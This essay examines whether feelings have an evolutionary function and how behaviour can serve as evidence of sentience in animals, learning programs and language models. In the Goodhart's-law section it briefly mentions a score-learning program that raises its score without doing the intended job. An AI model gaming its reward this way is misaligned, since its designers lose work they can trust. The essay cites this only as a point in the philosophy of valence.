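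How much of a coincidence remains depends on the number of separate laws. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each law is as likely to link a process to a good feeling as to a bad one. If ten kinds of harm each had their own process and their own law, the chance that all ten would feel bad would be

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. If a single process deals with all ten, the chance is one in two.

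Klein thinks that feelings are too complicated and precise to be an accident. He considers James's ways of recognising a by-product sensible. James thought the extreme fear of heights was one because it varies enormously between people and does more harm than good. By contrast, almost everyone finds a broken leg worse than a pulled hair, and a gallstone worse than chapped lips. In 1877 the writer Grant Allen, whose work James cited, listed dozens of pains and claimed that the worse of two pains usually comes from the greater threat to the body. Klein compares this precision to that of the triggerplant, an Australian flower that swings up a column to dab pollen on visiting insects. He argues that only selection could plausibly produce such an exact mechanism, but that selection can't have acted on feelings if epiphenomenalism is true.

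However, a triggerplant's shadow is intricate too, and selection did not favour the plant for its shadow. Selection could have made the brain respond more strongly to a broken leg than to a pulled hair, and a single law could make stronger responses feel worse. The match is also looser than Allen suggested, since pain often corresponds poorly to injury and many cancers do not hurt until late. Klein makes a better case by pointing out that different needs feel different. Thirst, a craving for salt and the pain of a sprained ankle differ in more than how unpleasant they are. To explain this, an epiphenomenalist needs either many laws or a general law that similar brain processes produce similar feelings and different ones produce different feelings.

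Even a general law would not explain why the process that makes animals avoid things feels bad rather than good. But people who think feelings have effects may not be able to explain this either.

### Swapping pleasure and pain

Corabi (2014), in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*, criticises James's argument, and Robinson agrees with part of the criticism. Suppose that feelings are separate from brain processes but do affect behaviour, and that the laws linking feelings to behaviour could have been different. Then there are at least three ways an animal might respond to a burn:

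| How the burn feels | What the feeling makes the animal do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | Pull away | Survives |
| Pleasant | Stay | Dies |
| Pleasant | Pull away | Survives |

Selection would eliminate the second animal, but the third would do as well as the first. So selection can explain why burns produce whichever feeling makes animals pull away, but not why that feeling is unpleasant. To explain that, James has to assume that unpleasant feelings lead to avoidance and pleasant ones to approach.

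The third animal, whose pleasure and pain have swapped effects, may be impossible. In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch argues that feelings produce their effects because of how they feel. If agony by its nature makes a creature try to escape it, then no such animal could exist, and James's explanation works. But it is hard to show that this connection is part of the nature of pain. It may seem inevitable only because nobody has experienced anything else.

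Corabi concludes that the evolutionary argument fails. Robinson is not persuaded that it forces people to give up epiphenomenalism, but he calls it formidable. To answer it, an epiphenomenalist must either explain why harmful things mostly hurt or cast doubt on everyone else's explanation. Robinson also rejects Corabi's demand for the most specific evidence available, such as the exact feeling that goes with a certain kind of cut. Natural selection requires only that a cut be unpleasant enough for the animal to avoid it, so no theory would predict the exact feeling. Robinson seems to be right, because the general pattern is what surprised James.

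### Are feelings brain processes?

Some philosophers say that feelings *are* brain processes, which would let feelings have effects without adding an extra cause. If the unpleasantness of a burn is a pattern of brain activity, it has all the effects of that activity. On this view, a physiologist who describes the activity without using the word "pain" has still described the pain, just as a chemist who explains how H₂O put out a fire has described the water. A complete explanation in terms of nerve cells would then not be evidence that feelings do nothing, because some of the activity it describes might be the feeling.

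This view doesn't guarantee that feelings are useful. Suppose the brain evaluates a burn and sends the result along two branches, one to areas that control learning and the other to an area whose activity has no further effect on behaviour. The unpleasantness helps the person learn if it is the evaluation itself, but not if it is the activity in the second area.

Much of the evidence about pain and emotion is ambiguous in this way. For example, people with pain asymbolia may have lost an unconscious evaluation of their injuries as well as the unpleasantness of pain. If feelings are brain processes, the unpleasantness might be that evaluation or a later process. To find out, researchers would need to identify brain activity that occurs always and only when the feeling does, then interfere with that activity alone and see whether behaviour changed.

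Robinson doubts that harmful things hurt because feelings are identical to brain processes. Even if unpleasantness is a certain property of nerve cells, we know nothing about the cells that explains why that property is unpleasantness rather than pleasantness. A defender of the identity could say that identities need no explanation. Once someone learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, it makes no sense to ask why Twain and Clemens were always in the same place. But we still need a reason to believe that unpleasantness and the brain process are the same thing. Brain recordings could show that they always occur together, but an epiphenomenalist would expect that too.

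The identity view makes it easier to see how feeling could have begun to evolve. Lacalli (2023), in *Consciousness and its hard problems*, points out that selection can improve experiences only if they are already linked to behaviour. If that link is separate from the experience, rudimentary forms of both must appear at the same time and then develop together. If the first faint feeling was itself a brain process, it could have affected behaviour as other brain processes do, without a separate link.

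### The zombie's brain

The zombie thought experiment is a well-known reason for doubting that feelings are brain processes. In one version, the zombie is an exact physical copy of a person but feels nothing. It says "ouch" when it touches a hot stove and avoids the stove a week later. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that because we can imagine such a creature without contradiction, explaining everything the brain does would not explain why anyone feels anything.

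Fitch and colleagues think that finding a function for feeling would undermine the thought experiment, because a creature without the feeling would eventually behave differently. They admit that this may beg the question against Chalmers, but they expect science to make feeling less mysterious, as it did with life, which people once thought required a vital force.

A discovery about real people would not refute Chalmers so easily. Suppose that people who lost the unpleasantness of burns stopped learning from them. Their brains would also have changed, whereas Chalmers's zombie has the brain of someone who still learns. Someone defending the zombie argument could therefore attribute the difference in learning to the change in the brain.

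The zombie thought experiment also doesn't show that feelings do nothing, because being able to imagine something doesn't make it possible. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water that is not H₂O, but such water could not exist. If pain is a brain process, an exact physical copy of a person in pain would also be in pain, even if we can imagine a copy that feels nothing.

Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, try to prove that zombies are impossible. They start with organisms that natural selection has shaped to be attracted to some states and repelled by others. To act well, such an organism has to learn which events it causes itself, and this gives it a simple kind of self. They argue that there is something it is like to be any organism with this kind of self, and that abilities like ours depend on having one. The proof depends on the step from self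 to experience. An insect's brain can cancel out the effects of its own movements, and robots can do something similar. Someone who thinks zombies are possible will ask why keeping track of one's own actions has to feel like anything.

### From signal to goal

In Moncoucy and colleagues' account, feelings have a function that has changed over time. An animal can't measure its own fitness, which is roughly how much it is likely to contribute to the next generation, but hunger, disgust and the pleasure of sex roughly indicate what is good or bad for it. Unlike a peacock's tail, which shows his condition to peahens, these signals are available only to the animal itself. Moncoucy and colleagues propose that they evolved together with the brain systems that use them for learning and choice. In their view, a signal feels like something only if the right systems use it.

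Animals could then begin to seek the feelings for their own sake. Sugar probably tastes good because it was once a scarce source of energy, but many people now eat so much of it that it harms them. People also masturbate, make art and jump off cliffs with parachutes because they enjoy it. Moncoucy and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law in economics, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They conclude that experiences are not mere by-products, because people seek the experiences themselves. Someone can order a dessert for its taste without knowing that she has opioid receptors.

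Moncoucy and colleagues offer this as an answer to the objection that an unfelt signal could have guided behaviour just as well. But an unfelt signal could also become a target. A program that learns from a score may find a way to raise it without doing the job its designers intended. Moncoucy and colleagues say that simple learning programs do not care about their scores as people care about their feelings. Such a program does care, though, if caring means pursuing something even when it no longer serves its original purpose. If they mean that the program feels nothing, they have assumed the difference they need to explain.

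People can also pursue something that has no effects. Explorers searched for El Dorado, a city of gold that did not exist, because of their beliefs about it. Similarly, a diner could go to a restaurant because she believes a dessert will be delicious, even if deliciousness never caused anything. Moncoucy and colleagues could reply that she believes this because she enjoyed the dessert last time. That is the natural explanation, but an epiphenomenalist would say that the brain process behind the enjoyment produced the belief.

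Their account may still be right about how feelings came to matter so much to animals, if feelings have effects. It also explains why people do so many enjoyable things that are bad for them. Moncoucy and colleagues accept that a creature could in principle have the same abilities without feeling, but think it would need a different evolutionary history from ours.

### What did selection favour?

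Even if selection favoured some experiences for their effects, others may be by-products. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, criticises theories that explain why valence is useful and then conclude that consciousness evolved because consciousness itself is useful. Selection might have favoured an ability to evaluate things as good or bad, and the feeling might have been a by-product of that ability.

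To rule out the possibility that feeling is a by-product that does nothing, a theory of valence has to show that an evaluation guides behaviour better because it is felt. Showing that valence is always felt would not be enough. Mikhalevich asks us to imagine that a quirk of development made all feathers, and so all wings, blue. Birds would fly just as well with feathers of another colour, so the blueness would not be an adaptation for flight. If evaluations can also occur unfelt, feeling might have begun as a by-product and become useful later, or the feeling and the evaluation might each contribute something different to a decision.

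Fitch and colleagues take her argument to be about affective and sensory experience. Selection might have favoured feelings of hunger and pain because they make an animal attend to its needs. Animals might then experience sights and sounds only because the same brain systems process them. Or selection might have favoured the experience of a stable world of objects, and animals might feel evaluations, such as pain, only because they form part of that experience. The feeling of pain would then not be what made pain useful.

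James's argument supports the first of these histories more, because it concerns only pleasure and pain. An animal that found burns delightful would keep injuring itself if delight made it seek more of them. But if ripe fruit had always looked green to an animal and leaves had always looked red, it could have found the fruit just as easily, so there is no similar coincidence to explain.

Mikhalevich does not think we should accept either kind of explanation by default. Traits that are complicated or use a lot of resources are often adaptations, but she argues that nobody yet has independent evidence that consciousness is either, which weakens Klein's appeal to complexity. Someone who says feeling is a by-product also has to identify the trait that selection favoured and explain why feeling comes with it. This is easy for the weight of a polar bear's coat, because selection favoured warmth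 and more fur weighs more, but nobody has found a comparable explanation for feeling.

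## Does performing these roles show that a creature feels?

A hermit crab that leaves its shell after a shock can't tell us whether the shock hurt. Researchers who think it did often argue by analogy with people. They argue that feeling pain helps people do certain things, such as learn what to avoid, and that the crab does the same things, so it probably feels pain too.

The philosopher Michael Tye defends the rule "same effect, same cause". If people respond to an injury in a certain way because it hurts, and an animal responds to a similar injury in the same way, we may infer that the animal is in pain, unless we have reason to think something else causes its behaviour. Birch objects in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that the inference depends on what counts as such a reason. Pain helps people learn to avoid harm, but nematode worms also learn to avoid harm, and so do rats'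 spinal cords after they are severed from the brain.

*Animal sentience* mentions an even simpler case, the paramecium, a single cell that backs away from acid and strong salt solution. Most people would say that a creature without a nervous system can't be in pain, whatever it does, but sceptics about fish pain say the same of creatures without a cortex. To rule out paramecia but not fish, we need a theory of what feeling requires, and Tye's rule was supposed to let us do without one.

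### How strong is the inference?

The inference is weak if something that feels nothing could easily behave in the same way. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, makes this precise:

odds after = odds before × P(behaviour | feeling) ÷ P(behaviour | no feeling).

The odds are the chance that the animal feels divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose we give an animal a 20% chance of feeling, or odds of 1 to 4. It then does something that 90% of feeling animals would do. If 60% of unfeeling animals would do it too, we multiply the odds by 1.5, and the chance rises only to about 27%. If just 10% of unfeeling animals would do it, we multiply by 9, and the chance rises to about 69%.

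When people do something unconsciously, or a simple machine does it, we learn that the behaviour is more likely to occur without feeling than we might have thought. This makes the behaviour weaker evidence of feeling, but rarely worthless.

Behavior can be evidence of feeling even if feeling has no function. The whistle on Huxley's steam engine doesn't help drive the engine, but anyone who hears it can tell that there is steam in the boiler. If one brain process causes both pain and caution in people, and rats have the same process, a rat's caution is evidence of pain even if the pain doesn't cause the caution. The inference is weaker for a crab, because its brain is so different from ours that another process may make it cautious, and nobody knows whether that process would also cause pain.

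### A worm as a control case

An animal that almost certainly feels nothing would be a useful comparison, because nothing it did would require feeling. Irvine (2020), in *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain*, uses the nematode *C. elegans*, which has little central processing. She admits this may beg the question, since someone could instead take the worm's abilities as evidence that it feels.

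Irvine finds that the worm meets several of the 14 criteria for animal pain that Lynne Sneddon and colleagues published in 2014. Harmful heat and toxic metals set off stress responses in its body. Morphine makes the worm less likely to avoid dangerous heat, and its own opioids dampen its response to harm when food is nearby. After a smell has been paired with acid, the worm can avoid that smell for up to 24 hours. It also accepts harm to get food.

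If the worm feels nothing, these behaviours can't be strong evidence of pain on their own, though a fish might do the same things in a different way and feel pain when it does them. For example, researchers often count it as a sign of pain if morphine stops an animal from reacting to an injury. But Irvine points out that animals with nociceptors also seem to have built-in ways of turning down the signals. A drug that acts on such a system should reduce the animal's reactions whether or not the animal feels anything.

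An injured animal's choice to take a painkiller seems to be stronger evidence that it feels pain. In one experiment, lame chickens learned to recognise food containing a painkiller by its colour, and then preferred it. But weaker signals from the leg might act as a reward in the chicken's brain without the chicken feeling any relief.

A behaviour can also be a good measure of how much pain an animal is in but poor evidence that it can feel pain at all. Researchers score pain in laboratory rats by the shape of their eyes, nose, cheeks and whiskers. If rats feel pain, these scores are probably a reliable guide to its intensity. But rats make these faces almost by reflex, so someone who doubts that rats feel pain would have little reason to change her mind. Irvine warns against using measures like this, developed in mammals, to decide whether fish or invertebrates feel.

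She is more impressed by spatial memory. Goldfish that got electric shocks in certain parts of a tank learned to avoid those places and remembered them for at least a day. The worm only moves from where a smell is strong to where it is weak, so it doesn't have to represent places. She also finds the way hermit crabs inspect a new shell more convincing than their trade-offs between shocks and shells. Those trade-offs may partly have reflected where the experimenters put the wires.

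Irvine trusts spatial memory largely because of Merker's theory that consciousness depends on a model of the body in its surroundings. The goldfish can do something that the worm can't, but this difference is evidence of pain only if one accepts a disputed theory.

### Learning and finding the way

In the Rethink Priorities review, Schukraft also gives little weight to simple conditioning, but he gives more to contextual learning, in which the meaning of a signal depends on the situation. For example, honeybees can learn that smell A means sugar and smell B doesn't when they see one colour, and the reverse when they see another. An animal that stored only one value for each smell would fail this test. However, a program could pass it by storing only four values, one for each combination of colour and smell.

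Schukraft also considers lasting avoidance of harm better evidence of feeling than a quick withdrawal, because nociception alone doesn't usually leave a long memory. He uses thresholds of 24 hours and 30 days but accepts that a few days mean more to a fruit fly than to a cow. The nematode is therefore a difficult case for anyone who relies on lasting avoidance, because it lives for only two or three weeks and a day is about a twentieth of its life.

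Navigation raises similar problems. Some single-celled organisms and many robots can find their way around a familiar area. Unfamiliar places may be harder to navigate without consciousness, since sleepwalkers can often get from the bedroom to the kitchen but usually can't find their way somewhere new. But sleepwalkers' brains differ in many ways from those of people who are awake, so their failure may have another cause.

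Slime moulds can find their way through mazes, though they have no brain. They leave slime as they move and avoid it while there is fresh ground to explore, so the slime acts as a memory outside the body. Jumping spiders, desert ants and octopuses can go round a barrier that hides their goal, so they apparently have to keep track of something they can't sense. Such detours are harder to explain by a simple rule, though a robot with a map could make them too.

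### Abilities that come and go together

Birch suggests a way to strengthen the evidence without settling on a full theory of consciousness. His facilitation hypothesis is that perceiving a stimulus consciously makes a cluster of abilities easier to use on that stimulus than perceiving it unconsciously does. The hypothesis leaves open whether any of these abilities requires consciousness. It is compatible with most theories, but not with the view that conscious perception makes no difference to what a creature can do.

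Two likely members of the cluster are trace conditioning, in which a gap separates the tone from the puff of air, and rapid reversal learning. In an experiment on reversal learning by Eoin Travers and colleagues, arrowheads appeared on a screen before a target, and people had to say which side the target was on. People responded faster on the side the arrowheads pointed to, even when a mask hid the arrowheads. But when the experimenters reversed the relationship between arrowheads and targets, people adapted within a block of 100 trials only if they could see the arrowheads.

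A third candidate is learning that combines different senses. Seeing someone's lips move can change which speech sound people hear, but in one experiment this effect vanished when flashing patterns hid the lips from awareness. Other researchers report that people can learn to connect sights with spoken names without being aware of either. Birch replies that those people may have heard the sounds without recognising them as names.

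Suppose a bee can do all three things. Since each might still happen without experience, the next step is to hide the stimulus from the bee, for example by showing a mask straight after it. If bees are like people, and Birch is right about people, the results should look like this:

| Task | Stimulus easy to see | Stimulus masked |
|---|---|---|
| Trace conditioning | Learns | Learns poorly or not at all |
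| Rapid reversal learning | Learns | Learns poorly or not at all |
| Combining two senses | Learns | Learns poorly or not at all |
| Delay conditioning, with no gap | Learns | Learns |

The bee can't confirm that it didn't see the stimulus. Birch answers that the pattern would be evidence both that the mask worked and that the abilities involve consciousness. Comparisons between species could strengthen the case if animals that evolved one of the abilities tended to evolve the others. He compares the cluster of abilities to the symptoms of a disease. The more symptoms a patient has, the stronger the evidence of the disease, although no symptom is the disease itself.

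Evidence from masking matters more than the number of abilities on the list. If two abilities each multiply the odds of feeling by 3, together they multiply them by 9, but only if having one doesn't make an unfeeling animal more likely to have the other. A large, flexible brain might give an animal all three abilities without any experience, and then the second and third would add little evidence to the first. If bees felt nothing, it would be more surprising for the same masks to disrupt the same abilities in them as in people.

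A signal weakened by masking may be enough for an easy task but not a hard one. The results in the table would then be the same even if bees were never conscious of anything. To rule this out, researchers would need a task that is as hard as the first three but that bees can still do under masking.

Tests of this kind are feasible, at least in monkeys. According to *Animal sentience*, researchers have used masks to separate two types of visual processing in macaques. But these tests are about perception, and a bee could consciously see a flower without finding anything pleasant or unpleasant.

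The biologist Marian Dawkins complains that researchers often find evidence of an affective state in an animal and assume that the animal feels it. To test this assumption, they would need to remove the feeling while leaving the rest of the affective state in place, much as a visual mask can stop people from consciously seeing a picture that their brains still process. The experiment with ketamine and puffs of air came closer to this than most, but the mice couldn't report whether the puffs had stopped being unpleasant.

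### Did feeling help to start the Cambrian explosion?

Evolutionary history might help when behaviour doesn't settle whether a creature feels. If feeling arose in some early animal, most of that animal's descendants may have inherited it. One speculative argument is that feeling arose around the time of the Cambrian explosion.

Several causes of the Cambrian explosion may have triggered one another. More oxygen allowed larger and more active bodies. Active animals could use eyes that worked at a distance, eyes made hunting easier, and hunting favoured animals with better defences. *Anomalocaris*, a swimming hunter about a metre long, had eyes roughly as good as a dragonfly's. If feeling helps animals learn, choose and respond to danger, it would have been especially useful to such hunters and their prey, so it might have been another cause of the explosion.

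The argument assumes that feeling does these jobs better than an unfelt process would, so it can't be evidence for that claim. Even people who find the argument plausible note that much of the new variety was in animals so simple that they probably felt nothing, although hunters that did feel could have driven their evolution. They also note that the Cambrian explosion may have been less sudden than it looks, because there are older fossils and genetic evidence suggests that many groups had separated long before it.

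Ginsburg and Jablonka argued in 2010 that associative learning helped to drive the Cambrian explosion. But there is some evidence that plants and single-celled organisms can form simple associations, in which case this ability may be much older. A more advanced kind, such as the unlimited associative learning they describe, could still have appeared during the explosion. Feeling might have made that kind of learning possible or only accompanied it.

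Octopuses make it harder to reconstruct how feeling evolved. Their last common ancestor with humans was probably a very simple animal, so if octopuses feel, either feeling evolved at least twice or that ancestor already had it. The first would suggest that feeling evolves fairly easily, and the second that it doesn't need much of a brain.

### Programs that fill the same roles

Some programs learn from rewards and choose between options by methods that programmers understand. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that we owe them a very small amount of moral concern because they learn much as animals do. He thinks that sentience comes in degrees, and that even someone who thinks it is all or nothing should give these programs some chance of having it.

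Tomasik also describes how easily a program could pass a single test of sentience. He imagines a robot that measures light, temperature and its own energy. It sends whichever reading is furthest from its usual level of reward to the rest of its program, which learns from the reading and records it. The robot roughly fits the theory that information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain. Most people would say that the robot feels nothing, but Tomasik thinks it is very slightly sentient. He recommends many varied tests, because it is harder to design a trivial program that passes them all.

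A similar problem arises with a test that researchers use on real animals. Some animals come to prefer places where they have had cocaine or morphine, which do not nourish them, and many scientists infer that the animals enjoyed the drugs. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) describe a simple program that must satisfy three separate needs to "survive" in a virtual world and can behave similarly. They think a system that tracks its needs in the right way would feel, and that its structure matters more than its behaviour. Someone who is sure the program feels nothing should give this behaviour less weight as evidence of feeling in animals.

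Even in a conscious program, some numbers that look like evaluations could not be feelings. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin suggests that a pleasant or unpleasant experience has to evaluate something that is happening or that the system imagines, and has to lead the system to pursue or avoid that thing, perhaps through further processing.

In a simple kind of training, a reward changes a program's settings after the program has produced its answer to an input. The reward doesn't affect how the program processes that input, so it can't be an experience of the input as good. Some programs give values to possible actions, but these values result from weighing up the actions, so Butlin thinks they are more like urges. A better candidate is the part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that evaluates possible future positions and so influences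 its next move. All this concerns which states could be felt if a program were conscious, and leaves open whether any program is.

### Feelings in borrowed words

Large language models, which learn to predict text, often write as though they had feelings. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three studies that looked for functional valence in these models. A state has functional valence if it does what pleasure or displeasure does, whether or not the system feels it.

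In one study, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found patterns of activity in a model for 171 emotions. The main difference between these patterns corresponded closely to how pleasant people rate the emotions (the correlation was 0.81). In another, researchers asked 56 models which of two conversations had made them happier, and the answers were fairly consistent. When models could end a conversation, they tended to end the ones they rated badly, though this was much clearer in some models than in others. In a third study, researchers trained a small model to find its way through a maze. An internal signal tracked its success both in the maze and on unrelated tasks, such as maths problems.

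Williams accepts that all three studies found states that vary in strength, have a positive and a negative end, and respond to events in regular ways. But a belief about how happy someone else is could have the same properties. The Anthropic researchers found that the model used the same patterns for the emotions of its own character, the user and people in stories. None of the studies tested whether the states make a model pessimistic about ambiguous signals, as shaking seems to do to honeybees, or whether a model would act to change its own state, as people do when they take a painkiller. Williams concludes that the evidence neither establishes functional valence in language models nor rules it out.

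What the models write is even weaker evidence that they feel. When a friend writes "I'm so pleased", it is usually because she is. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text by people who had feelings, so it is likely to produce the same words in the same situations even if it feels nothing. The probability of the words is then almost the same whether or not the model feels, so by Bayes' formula they barely change the odds that it does. The same is true of any other behaviour that the model could have picked up from descriptions of people. This problem does not arise for a crab that leaves its shell after a shock, because the crab did not learn to do so from such descriptions.

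Williams discusses whether a model acts out a character. The model learns from its training text to represent many kinds of people, and later training makes it favour one character, a helpful assistant. In the Anthropic study, the patterns active when the assistant expressed sadness unprompted were also active when a user asked it to play someone sad, which fits the idea that the model is acting in both cases. Some philosophers reply that such a character might have mental states of its own. Imitation therefore doesn't rule out feeling, but it makes the model's own account of its feelings a poor guide to whether it feels anything.

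### Two kinds of mistake

If people wrongly conclude that an animal feels nothing, they may go on hurting it. *Animal sentience* cites an estimate that farmers raise at least 250 billion crabs, shrimps, lobsters and related animals each year. Workers boil some of these animals alive and remove the claws of others. Wrongly concluding that an animal feels forces businesses to follow pointless rules and may divert money and care from creatures that could benefit from them.

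One way to weigh these risks is to take a precaution when

chance of feeling × suffering prevented if it feels > cost of the precaution.

Suppose that the burden of stunning a crab before boiling it is 1 unit, and that stunning would spare the crab 50 units of suffering if crabs feel. Stunning is then worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that crabs feel. A more burdensome precaution, or one that would prevent only mild discomfort, would be worthwhile only if the chance were higher.

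People often can't agree on such numbers, so Birch proposed a simpler rule for animal welfare law. It would allow precautions for a group of animals once there is at least one credible sign of sentience from an agreed list. Crabs and octopuses would qualify, and insects might, depending on the list. *Animal sentience* reports that some critics would require at least two signs from independent research. Requiring two would make the law less likely to protect animals that feel nothing, but more likely to leave out some that suffer.
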